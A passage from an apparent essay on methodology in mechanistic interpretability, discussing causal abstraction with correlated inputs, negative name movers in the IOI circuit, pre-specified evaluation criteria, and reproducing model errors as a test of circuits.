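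Even clearly defined variables can mislead if the inputs are too limited. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a hypothetical model with two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1. The output depends on only one of them. An explanation that names the other input as the cause can still satisfy a formal definition of causal abstraction, a relation meant to hold when a simpler causal model correctly represents a more detailed one. That explanation predicts every output correctly while the inputs match, but fails when one is 0 and the other is 1.

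One commenter replied that any causal model requires assumptions about its inputs. For any explanation that is valid on a set of inputs, there is another model that behaves identically on that set but differs on some new input. Another commenter pointed out that real models learn shortcuts that work only on typical inputs, and suggested that such explanations state the condition under which they hold, in this case that the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that the explanation would then predict correctly but still wouldn't be a good one, because it would name the wrong input. A researcher with access to the network can set the two inputs to different values and see which one the output follows, but only if they think to do so.

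### Results that could have gone the other way

A criterion constrains researchers if it can produce a result they didn't expect or want. Wang and colleagues, for example, didn't expect to find the negative name movers, and heads that work against the right answer have no obvious place in an algorithm for producing it. But the search didn't exclude heads that lowered the logit difference, and Zhang and Nanda later detected both negative name movers with two different reference prompts.

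These heads also help to explain some of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues' additions to the circuit include five first-layer heads at the position of the correct name. Restoring them makes the ordinary name movers retrieve that name less and the negative name movers retrieve it more, and both changes favour the wrong answer. Patching these two changes alone reproduced 35 of the 137 new errors. A researcher who kept only the components that fitted the expected algorithm could have justified this by the better faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' naive circuit, but would have lost part of the explanation of the errors.

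A surprising component is more convincing if the researchers fixed the criterion beforehand. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC search missed the negative heads when it used the logit difference, so a researcher who didn't want those heads in the circuit could have changed the settings until the search left them out. Researchers have still more freedom when they make decisions after looking at the components, such as when they group features by hand in attribution graphs. Zhang and colleagues recommend specifying circuit sizes before the final evaluation, and Joshi and colleagues' proposal would similarly commit researchers to a definite claim.

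The extended IOI circuit shows why stating a limit is useful. Zhang and colleagues had allowed it to lose at most 0.5 percentage points of agreement on correct answers. It met this limit on the 26,000 sentences but lost 0.85 points on a fresh sample of 5,200. Without the limit, that would have looked like a small loss in exchange for reproducing so many more of the model's errors.

Agreement between teams would be further evidence only if the teams could have disagreed. The four IOI circuits in the error study came from one manual analysis and three algorithms, and all four missed most of the model's errors. They shared a definition of the task, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem. Researchers also sometimes test an algorithm by checking whether it recovers a circuit that people found by hand, which can reward it for repeating what those people selected. A stronger test would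 give two teams the same model and question, let them choose their own prompts and methods, and compare the components they found before either team saw the other's results.

Predicting errors is a stricter test when there are many possible answers. IOI has only one possible wrong name, so any circuit that fails on a sentence the model also gets wrong gives the same answer as the model. The docstring task has 14 candidates, and a subtraction task that Zhang and colleagues also used has 100, so a circuit has to reproduce the model's particular mistake.

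Error agreement can improve without a better account of the mechanism. For one Qwen-2.5 circuit on the harder ARC questions, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the output by a fixed amount for each answer letter. Error agreement rose from 38.5 to 62.8 per cent and agreement on correct answers from 59.3 to 70.3 per cent, although the circuit hadn't changed. They therefore treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

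New inputs can test the proposed mechanism more directly. Williams and colleagues recommend studying unexpected behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown, as well as success at a task. The finding about objects could be tested this way. Zhang and colleagues changed only what the added heads read at the object's position and left the sentence as it was. If the object influences the full model as they describe, changing the sentence so that Courtney gives a snack instead of a bone should often correct the model's answer too. If it rarely did, their account of these errors would be wrong or incomplete, no matter how many of them the extended circuit reproduced.
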